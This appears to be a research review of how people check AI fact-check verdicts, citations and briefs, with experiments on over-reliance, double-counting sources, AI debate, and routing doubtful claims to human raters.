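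### The Ninth Circuit's two reversal rates

Accurate quotations can mislead, as in the gold brief about the Ninth Circuit from the dataset by Fan and colleagues. The brief addressed a claim that the court's reversal rate was close to 80%. It gave a median rate of about 70% for all federal circuits, but gave the Ninth Circuit's rate as 2.50 per thousand.

Almost certainly, the 70% is a share of the few decisions the Supreme Court reviews, and the 2.50 per thousand is a share of all decisions. If the 80% in the claim is also a share of reviewed decisions, and the figures cover the same years, the Supreme Court reviews about 3.1 of every thousand Ninth Circuit decisions (2.50 ÷ 0.80).

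| Out of 10,000 Ninth Circuit decisions | |
|---|---|
| Decisions the Supreme Court reviews | about 31 |
| Decisions it reverses | 25 |
| Reversals as a share of reviewed decisions | 80% |
| Reversals as a share of all decisions | 0.25% |

The figure to compare with the 70% median is therefore 80%, which puts the Ninth Circuit a little above a typical circuit. A reader who compared 70% with 0.25% instead would think that the Supreme Court overturns a typical circuit 280 times as often as the Ninth. Someone who hears the "80%" in the claim may make a different mistake and think that four in five of the court's rulings are overturned, when 99.75% of them stand.

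Opening the links might not help, because the quotations could match their sources word for word. The brief lacks the figure that matters, the Ninth Circuit's reversal rate among reviewed cases. The quotation about the median also refers to "the same time period", but the brief omits the sentence that specifies it.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people don't accept machine output simply out of bias or blind trust. They weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, a person checks an answer when:

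chance of an error × value of catching it > effort of checking

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and always finds an error if there is one, and each error caught saves 20 minutes of corrections later. Checking then saves time on average only if more than 10% of answers are wrong.

| Share of answers wrong | Expected saving per check | Best choice | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
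| 20% | 4 minutes | Check | 0 |
| 12% | 2.4 minutes | Check | 0 |
| 8% | 1.6 minutes | Accept | 80 |
| 2% | 0.4 minutes | Accept | 20 |

When the machine's error rate falls from 12% to 8%, the checker stops checking and the number of missed errors rises from 0 to 80. With many checkers the change would be more gradual, since each has a different threshold. But checking would still decline as the machine improved, and for a while more errors could get through than before.

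Checks also miss some errors. If reading the cited page reveals only half of them, the expected saving halves, and checking is worthwhile only when more than 20% of answers are wrong. Reading the cited page may not reveal an omitted source at all, so it isn't worth even a few seconds as a check for that kind of error.

A reader can also ignore the answer, an option that *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes in a similar model. Suppose a correct answer saves 10 minutes of work and accepting a wrong one still wastes 20. If a check takes 2 minutes, checking is the best option when the answer has between a 20% and a 90% chance of being right. Below that range it is better to ignore the answer, and above it to trust the answer without checking. The range narrows as checks take longer, and once they take more than 6 minutes and 40 seconds, checking is never the best option.

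Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong ones in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no difference in small and medium mazes, where people could check the exit themselves fairly easily. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where following the route was much less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow and helped less. Over-reliance also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

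These results support the account's claims about effort and reward. The main comparisons held the AI's accuracy constant, so they don't test whether people check less as an AI improves. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because a route through a wall is more obviously wrong than a misleading statistic.

People's descriptions of when they check AI answers fit the account fairly well. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people surveyed said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, they knew less about the subject or the answer seemed illogical. Another said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". About 11% of participants said they didn't verify answers at all.

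Checking only the answers that look odd saves time, but it misses errors that look plausible. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people using an ordinary AI assistant didn't check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. One particular display of the model's uncertainty helped people direct their checking, but they still clicked links for only 20.4% of wrong answers, compared with 11.8% of right ones.

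### Counting one source twice

A checker who looks beyond the brief may still become too confident. After reading it, she might search for the claim, find a page that agrees with the brief and feel surer. Her added confidence is justified only if the page contains evidence that the brief didn't.

Suppose a fact-checker starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false. A news agency report supports it, and such reports are right 80% of the time. The odds that the claim is true are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But she doesn't see the report. She reads a brief that summarises it, then finds a newspaper that has reprinted it. If she treats these as two independent sources, she multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. She expects to be wrong in about 6 such cases out of 100, but she will be wrong in 20.

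The same mistake can also change her verdict. Suppose she then finds an official record that contradicts the claim, and records like this are right 85% of the time. If she counted the agency report once, she would give the claim a 41% chance of being true. Because she counts it twice, she gives the claim a 74% chance and judges it true.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when double-counting makes a person less accurate than she would be without the machine. Their model concerns estimating a quantity, such as the size of a crowd. Let *b* be the strength of her background knowledge, *h* the strength of her own evidence and *a* the strength of the machine's evidence, with *T* = *b* + *h* + *a*. Let λ be the share of the machine's evidence that she already has. Her average squared error is then:

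without the machine: 1 ÷ (*b* + *h*)

with the machine, if she double-counts: 1 ÷ *T* + 2λ*a* ÷ *T*²

If *b* = 1, *h* = 3 and *a* = 1, and the fact-checker has already seen everything the machine used (λ = 1), her average squared error without the machine is 0.25. With it, her error rises to 0.28, although she believes it has fallen to 0.20. For these values of *b*, *h* and *a*, the machine makes her less accurate whenever she has already seen more than 62.5% of its evidence.

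More generally, a weak machine harms someone who double-counts evidence if she already knows more than half of its evidence. Even then, a stronger machine can help, but only if it adds enough new evidence to outweigh the double-counting. Amin and colleagues haven't tested the model on fact-checkers.

Overlap between a brief and a checker's own search is probably common. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search, so about 70% did. Someone who searches after reading a summary will therefore often come across its sources again. This figure doesn't measure λ, however, because two pages on one site can contain different evidence and few people read every result.

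### How rarely people open the links

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

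These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for search wording and individual habits, but the overviews may not have caused all of them. The 1% is also slightly too low because it covers only the first three links in each overview.

Most people using Google aren't trying to check a claim, so experiments give a better idea of what a checker would do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions in March 2024. They inspected a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had any, and 42% of those who saw citations did so at least once. These figures may overstate how much people read, because hovering over a citation to see its web address seems to have counted as inspecting it. The rate was higher, at about a quarter, in Kim and colleagues' experiment with obscure questions. It also matters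 how close the evidence is to the task, as people made heavy use of it when Warren and colleagues placed it inside the task window.

### Why citations and fluent text inspire trust

A link can make an answer more convincing even to people who don't open the link. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the United States search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccination. Adding reference links to AI answers increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invented or broken links had the same effect as valid ones.

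Ding and colleagues found a similar effect with links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one. People who inspected the links trusted the answers less, though they may have looked because they were already suspicious.

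The number of citations doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of six chatbots but ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 ranked second for citations and fifth for accuracy. The two rankings were not significantly correlated, although with six chatbots only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

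Fluent writing can also hide errors, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this happens after models are trained on people's preferences. Smoothing the text may also remove qualifications that would make a reader cautious. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted answers less when coloured highlights showed the model's level of certainty, even when some of the highlights indicated high certainty. A brief that omits uncertainties could therefore seem more trustworthy than one that states them.

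Exact figures may have a similar effect, but none of these experiments compared the same answer with and without numbers. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, many people accepted the false answers, which included precise percentages, but the answers also differed in other ways.

However, people don't trust everything a machine writes. In a study by Li and Aral, participants who were told that AI had produced the information trusted it less than participants who saw the same information as ordinary search results.

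### When accepting an answer is reasonable

Not checking can be sensible. In the earlier example with 2% of answers wrong, checking 1,000 answers would take 2,000 minutes and save only 400 minutes. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues that people can't be called over-reliant until someone defines how much checking would be best. It questions whether inspectors should spend much time looking for the one faulty chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI system might miss. People who intervene can also introduce errors by overruling correct output.

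A missed error is not necessarily a failure of judgement. Someone who accepts every answer from a machine that is right 98% of the time will accept all of its errors. By the usual measure that is complete over-reliance, but it may still be the best use of their time.

The argument depends on how much harm an error does, though, and a false fact-check can do more harm than a bad chocolate bar. If a newsroom spends ten hours on corrections and complaints after publishing a mistake, a 2-minute check that would catch it is worthwhile whenever more than 1 answer in 300 is wrong. Xu and colleagues found no proper support for about 1 claim in 9. Even if only a tenth of those were false, about 1 claim in 90 would be wrong, so the newsroom should check every claim. A paid worker who earns the same for right and wrong verdicts has much less reason to check, because the mistake harms other people.

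## Designs meant to keep checkers from deferring

Designers can try to help people catch more AI errors by making checking easier or by requiring it. Researchers have tested four approaches with factual claims: putting the evidence next to the verdict, splitting a claim into parts, asking checkers for their own answer before showing the AI's, and presenting opposing arguments generated by two AI systems. Any of these can also make people reject good advice, so a fair test has to measure both how often people catch errors and how often they reject good advice.

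### Evidence beside the verdict

In most experiments, few people click on links. In their 2026 experiment, *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues instead put the source documents inside the task window. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score, and two boxes that opened to show the documents the AI had used. The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

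One group also read reasons for the verdict. Another read an explanation of the AI's certainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and how each had raised or lowered that certainty. The last group got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the score.

| | Reasons for the certainty | Reasons for the verdict | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
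| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Overall, people followed correct advice 73% of the time and incorrect advice 36% of the time. The groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, but with about 70 people in each, the experiment could have been too small to detect a difference of several points. People who got no explanations read more of the evidence but made similar decisions, so the explanations may have saved some reading without making decisions much worse.

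Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance by showing people where the evidence conflicted. Some participants found them confusing, and one example shows why. The AI rated as false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said this as evidence against the claim, then cited a fragment of the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as evidence for it.

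In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026), who also worked on the experiment, distinguishes between explanations that reflect how a model reached its answer and explanations that help the user. The windmill explanation may faithfully describe what influenced the model, but it doesn't tell the checker that the model misread a headline, which the checker needs to know.

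The certainty score influenced people, who used 63% of the verdicts with a score above 50% and 47% of those with a lower score. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that high-scoring verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-scoring ones, so the score couldn't help anyone in this experiment. In practice, it would help only if a model's high-scoring verdicts were right more often.

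The experiment doesn't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had it. The 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues tests this better. In that experiment, adding passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy by only 8 points, which could be due to chance.

Participants also had an easier job than a fact-checker. The instructions told them to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable, and Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources. Some participants said the missing names made the evidence hard to trust, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

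People who choose to do more research haven't yet reached a verdict. They still have to find the right answer if the one they rejected was wrong, and if it was right they have lost time but haven't made a mistake. At the average rates, a person who saw all eight claims would accept 1.4 wrong verdicts and reinvestigate 1.1 right ones.

In the first version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked whether the claim was true or false and set no time limit. They changed this after three test sessions because people often read the documents and ignored the AI. Three people are very weak evidence, but this suggests that asking checkers about the claim rather than the AI's answer could reduce deference. Evidence-only assistance, which Google DeepMind has tested, goes further by leaving out the AI's verdict.

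### Checking a claim in parts

A single verdict can hide an error in one part of a claim. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would find such errors if they checked each part separately. One claim was that a treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, was meant to bring services into the multilateral trading system and that every member of the World Trade Organization has joined it. GPT-3.5 split this claim into three statements. A smaller model judged each statement using Wikipedia documents, and the system combined the results into a verdict.

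The 233 participants judged ten claims, of which the AI got seven right. Everyone first answered using the documents, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The four groups worked in different ways. The accuracy figures below are averages of the results for individual claims.

| What people did | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
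| Judged the whole claim, then saw the verdict and the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Judged each part, then saw the verdict and the AI's steps | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Judged each part and rated every document, then saw the verdict and the AI's steps | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Across all four groups, people were 66% accurate and the AI was 70% accurate, so on average people would have done better by accepting every AI verdict.

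Showing the AI's steps increased over-reliance. When people first gave the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one, those who saw only the AI's verdict kept their own answer 73% of the time, compared with 47% for those who also saw the steps. People who had judged each part themselves kept their answer 65% of the time, so judging the parts undid most of the harm from showing the steps.

But it also led to under-reliance. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, those who had checked the parts switched 48% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the verdict. That difference was not statistically significant, but people who had checked the parts agreed with the AI significantly less overall.

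He and colleagues conclude that checking in parts can help when the AI's advice is misleading, which is true when the comparison is with showing people the steps without making them check anything. Compared with showing only the verdict, checking in parts raised accuracy on one misleading claim from 9% to 26% and on another from 59% to 63%, but lowered it on the third from 33% to 15%. Average accuracy on the three claims didn't change, and accuracy on the claims the AI got right fell by 7 percentage points.

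One claim accounts for much of that loss, which shrinks from 7 points to 3 without it. The claim concerned Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief who had served in the US Navy, and the documents didn't contain enough evidence for one of its three parts. The AI correctly called the claim true. Of the people who judged it as a whole and saw only the verdict, 80% agreed, compared with 50% of those who judged it in parts.

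People seem to reject a whole claim when they can't confirm one part of it. Irons and colleagues suspected this of participants who saw only three passages. The experiment scored this as an error, but a newsroom might not, because a professional who can't confirm part of a claim has good reason not to publish a verdict of true. Current systems should also leave fewer such gaps, because they search better than the 2024 system did.

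Among people who checked claims in parts, the half who judged the parts more accurately scored 70% on the whole claims, and the other half scored 58%. He and colleagues take this as evidence that checking in parts works when people do it well. But people who are good at judging small claims are probably good at judging large ones too, however the task is set up.

The fourth group had to rate how useful each document was, which was meant to force them to read closely. But they were the least accurate group and reported significantly more mental effort than the others. He and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for this version, or about 3 minutes per claim.

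### Own judgement first

Someone who sees the machine's answer first may judge everything else in light of it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the person has given their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or design that interrupts automatic acceptance. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), an influential early experiment found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best.

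The results vary with the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three designs meant to make people think before accepting the AI's recommendations failed to reduce bias from those recommendations. The designs helped least with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports a test in which 552 US adults judged factual claims about health. One group saw the AI's verdict and explanation before answering. Another saw evidence first and had to give an initial judgement before seeing the same verdict and explanation. A third practised with sources and no AI. In a short test with the AI still available, people who judged first were 92.1% accurate, compared with 88.6% for those who saw the verdict first.

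This result eases the worry that people who commit to an answer first will cling to it and reject good advice. But the AI in this experiment was always right, so the experiment can't show whether judging first protects people from wrong advice, which is the purpose of the design. People who judged first also had a chance to revise their answer, so order wasn't the only difference between the groups. Trattner found no lasting advantage when participants judged new claims without AI about eight days later.

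Other experiments on factual claims included wrong advice, but everyone in them judged first. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people rated ten health statements, saw a simulated fact-checker's verdict that was wrong half the time, and could then change their rating. Studies like this can show how firmly people hold on to their first answer, but they can't measure the effect of judging first because no group saw the verdict first.

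The best figures on this come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. In half the sessions, they first gave an answer and then questioned a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a verdict chosen at random. The overall figures for these sessions are calculated from the results for each combination of first answer and advice.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
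|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right verdict | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong verdict | 61% | 37% |

The adviser raised and lowered accuracy by about the same amount, so people could hardly tell good advice from bad. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it. The final 37% is close to the 35% in the experiment by Si and colleagues, where people saw ChatGPT's explanation without judging first. The two experiments used different claims and different people, so this isn't a proper comparison, but it gives no sign that answering first offers much protection against a persuasive adviser.

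A newsroom that wanted checkers to judge a claim before seeing the AI's verdict would probably have to require it. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 readers a browser extension for checking statistical claims against the underlying data. It offered an AI verdict, a chatbot, a searchable table and a tool for making charts. Some readers started with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, some started by hand, and others did both side by side. They mainly used charts to check the AI's conclusions.

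### Two advisers arguing opposite sides

A single AI adviser can leave out anything that weakens its case. A second adviser arguing for the opposite verdict has a reason to point out the omission. Si and colleagues tried a simple version of this, in which people read two fixed ChatGPT explanations, one for each verdict. In a debate, the advisers can also reply to each other.

The COVID-19 experiment tested this in its other sessions, which had three rounds of debate and questions. Both copies of GPT-4o had access to reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in these sessions, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in those with a single adviser. Debate also led fewer people to abandon a right answer. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

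The comparison favours debate because the single adviser was wrong half the time, far more often than a good current system. Let *p* be the share of verdicts that the adviser gets right. If people react to its advice as they did in this experiment, a single adviser leads to higher accuracy than debate when:

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*) > 0.70

*p* > 0.33 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.70

The break-even point is the same as for explanations and passages in the experiment by Si and colleagues. People would be about 79% accurate with an adviser that is right 90% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. Debate is therefore most useful where machine verdicts are unreliable. A session with either an adviser or a debate took about 11 minutes, much longer than reading an explanation.

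A more recent experiment used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They then read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, again assigned a side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

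The 16-point rise is less impressive given that people would have scored 50% by guessing. The researchers had recruited participants so that about half held a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain the low starting point. The final scores are a fairer comparison, but chance could account for the 9-point gap between them, since only about 90 people judged debates and about 80 questioned a single adviser.

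Combining several people's judgements worked better. When small groups voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A newsroom could use these ratings to decide which claims need a second checker.

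According to the same paper, earlier experiments found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see, but was less reliable when they had no such advantage. Fact-checkers can usually open the sources themselves, so they may gain less from a debate than someone who has to rely on the two advisers.

Adding a verdict to an AI debate brings back the problem of people deferring to the AI. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) had teams of GPT-4o agents debate claims from Snopes using evidence from Wikipedia, while other agents picked the winner. Participants then saw the transcript, the evidence and the verdict. Each of the 200 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true, and the table averages the results for true and false claims.

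| What people saw | Machine verdict right | Machine verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 66% | 64% |
| Debate with the machine's verdict | 81% | 47% |
| Snopes article | 87% | 82% |
| Snopes article and debate with the machine's verdict | 90% | 72% |

A wrong verdict lowered accuracy by 17 points compared with no help, even though people could read the arguments against it. It also lowered accuracy by 10 points among people who had the correct Snopes article in front of them. People still believed well-argued mistakes even though Han and colleagues had warned everyone that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and paid a bonus for right answers.

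### The designs compared

The experiments used different claims and people, so their scores can't be compared directly. The table shows how each design changed the result within its own experiment. The figures for Warren and colleagues are the share of right verdicts that people used and the share of wrong verdicts that they declined. For debate, both columns show the same overall accuracy because the single adviser's side was random.

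| Design | Compared with | Machine right | Machine wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with an explanation (Si and colleagues) | Explanation alone | 87% → 87% | 35% → 43% | 1.0 → 2.7 minutes |
| Reasons for the certainty (Warren and colleagues) | Reasons for the verdict | 76% → 71% | 61% → 68% | Under 4 minutes on average |
| Checking in parts (He and colleagues) | Verdict alone | 86% → 80% | 34% → 34% | About 3 minutes allowed |
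| Own judgement first (Trattner) | Verdict first | 89% → 92% | Not tested | – |
| Two fixed arguments (Si and colleagues) | One explanation | 87% → 73% | 35% → 56% | – |
| Live debate (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | Single adviser | 84% → 70% | 37% → 70% | About 11 minutes for both |

The two designs that helped checkers most when the machine was wrong also hurt them most when it was right. Both designs present two sides and no overall verdict. For every 1,000 claims checked with a machine that is right 90% of the time, replacing a single adviser with a debate would correct about 33 wrong verdicts and make about 124 correct ones wrong.

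Passages are the only addition in the table that raised accuracy on wrong answers without lowering it on right ones, although the gain was small enough to be due to chance. If the gain is real, adding passages to the same 1,000 claims would take 28 more hours of reading and prevent about 8 wrong verdicts, or one for every three and a half hours. That would be worth it for a newsroom that spends ten hours dealing with each mistake it publishes, but probably not for someone checking posts out of curiosity.

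## When the machine alone is more accurate than the assisted checker

Most experiments on briefs compare people who have help with people who don't. Fewer measure how accurate the machine is on its own, and sometimes it is more accurate than the people it assists. In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by He and colleagues, for example, the AI alone scored about 4 percentage points higher than people who saw its explanations or verdicts.

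This pattern is also common outside fact-checking. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. However, their 2024 analysis of mostly older kinds of AI had found the same pattern. In those 2024 results, combining person and AI gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026).

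The arithmetic explains why a strong machine is hard to improve on. A checker who sees the machine's verdicts raises accuracy above the machine's own only if she corrects more wrong verdicts than she spoils right ones. Suppose she rejects 10% of the right ones:

| Machine's accuracy | Right verdicts she spoils, per 100 claims | Wrong verdicts available to correct | Share of wrong verdicts she must catch to break even |
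|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 30 | 23% |
| 80% | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 5 | Impossible |

In Si and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 35% of the wrong explanations. A brief can therefore make a person more accurate but still less accurate than a good machine. One possible solution is to let the machine judge the claims it is likely to get right and give people only the rest.

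### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. One typical sentence, about nutrients in lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority vote as the correct answer.

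The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about them and give a rating. To measure its confidence, Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that broke the formatting rules, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common rating as the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that gave it as the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the AI's rating was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

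The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Paid workers who did their own research were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote. (An appendix to the same paper gives 84.7% for this vote without explaining the difference.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which was higher than either the AI or the workers achieved alone, a result known as complementarity.

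The gain is small because it comes from only 280 sentences. The workers got about 200 of them right and the AI about 169, a difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the whole set. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, each extra correct verdict took roughly two hours of paid work. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which may slightly overstate the gain, although other cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

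Routing by confidence also misses errors. The AI made about 236 errors, and only 111 of them were in the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences the AI classified confidently, so no person would have seen them.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. The AI was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was assisting. The researchers ran ten versions of the task at the same time with separate groups of about 72 workers. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual workers. Where the paper's text doesn't state a figure, "better" and "worse" mean that accuracy differed from that of the group without help by more than chance is likely to explain.

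| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI's rating right | AI's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning, but no rating (with or without confidence) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Rating alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
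| Rating and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and rating | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated) |
| Quotations, reasoning, rating and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite ratings | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Workers over-relied on the AI whenever they saw its rating together with its reasoning or its confidence score. When they saw the rating and reasoning, their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong fell from 61.5% to about 45%, which cancelled most of the gain on those it got right. Showing the confidence score didn't prevent over-reliance, even though the score was fairly well calibrated and was low for all of these sentences. Warning workers that the information could be misleading didn't prevent it either.

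Evidence-only assistance, which showed search results and quotations but no conclusions, was the only version that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This is probably because an AI can find the right page but misread it. Workers can still read the quotation correctly themselves, but they may adopt the AI's mistake if they also see its reasoning.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Quotations raised accuracy by 6 points. If they had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2.3% of the time (p = 0.023). But with nine kinds of help tested, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 19%, assuming the comparisons are independent. In a repeat with bonuses, quotations added only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

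The bonus doubled workers' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and rating still relied on the AI too much. Higher rewards had reduced over-reliance in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where errors were easier to spot.

Workers took longer per sentence with all nine kinds of help, and longest with search results alone, probably because they had more to read. For doubtful claims, evidence-only assistance therefore seems to improve accuracy but take more time, whereas the briefs in the 2020 experiment by Fan and colleagues improved accuracy and saved time.

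### Practised raters stopped benefiting

Jain and colleagues later ran the task again with the same pool of workers, many of whom now had more practice at checking facts.

| | Earlier rounds | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Individual workers without help, all sentences | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Individual workers without help, doubtful sentences | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| AI combined with workers' vote, no help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
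| AI combined with workers' vote, search results and quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| AI combined with workers' vote, full output with confidence | Not tested | 88.9% |

In the earlier rounds, evidence-only assistance appeared to raise combined accuracy by 2 points, from 89.3% to 91.3%. In the later round it added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The full output lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

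Practice may also explain part of the earlier gain. The 89.3% came from the first round, while the 91.3% came from an extra round open to everyone who had already taken part, so those workers had more experience as well as quotations. The ten-way comparison is fairer because its groups worked at the same time, and it did show a benefit for workers at that stage. These results suggest that quotations help people who are fairly new to the task but add little for people who have learned to find the evidence themselves.

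The workers may not all have improved, since those who kept coming back could have been better checkers from the start. Either way, the later group resembles professional fact-checkers more than the earlier one does. A newer assistant might still help them if it finds sources they would miss.

### When people trust themselves too much

In another experiment, people made the opposite mistake and gave the AI too little weight. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 US adults to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer,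 plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%, but which was more accurate depended on the probability GPT-4o gave. When it gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following GPT-4o would have been no better than tossing a coin. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed it.

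People can under-respond to advice because they distrust it or because they are overconfident in their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues found mainly overconfidence. People were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. This may not hold for experts, since an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but weren't overconfident.

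Seeing GPT-4o's estimates also cut people's time and searching by roughly 10% on average. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. The reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of people's own information, except on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false.

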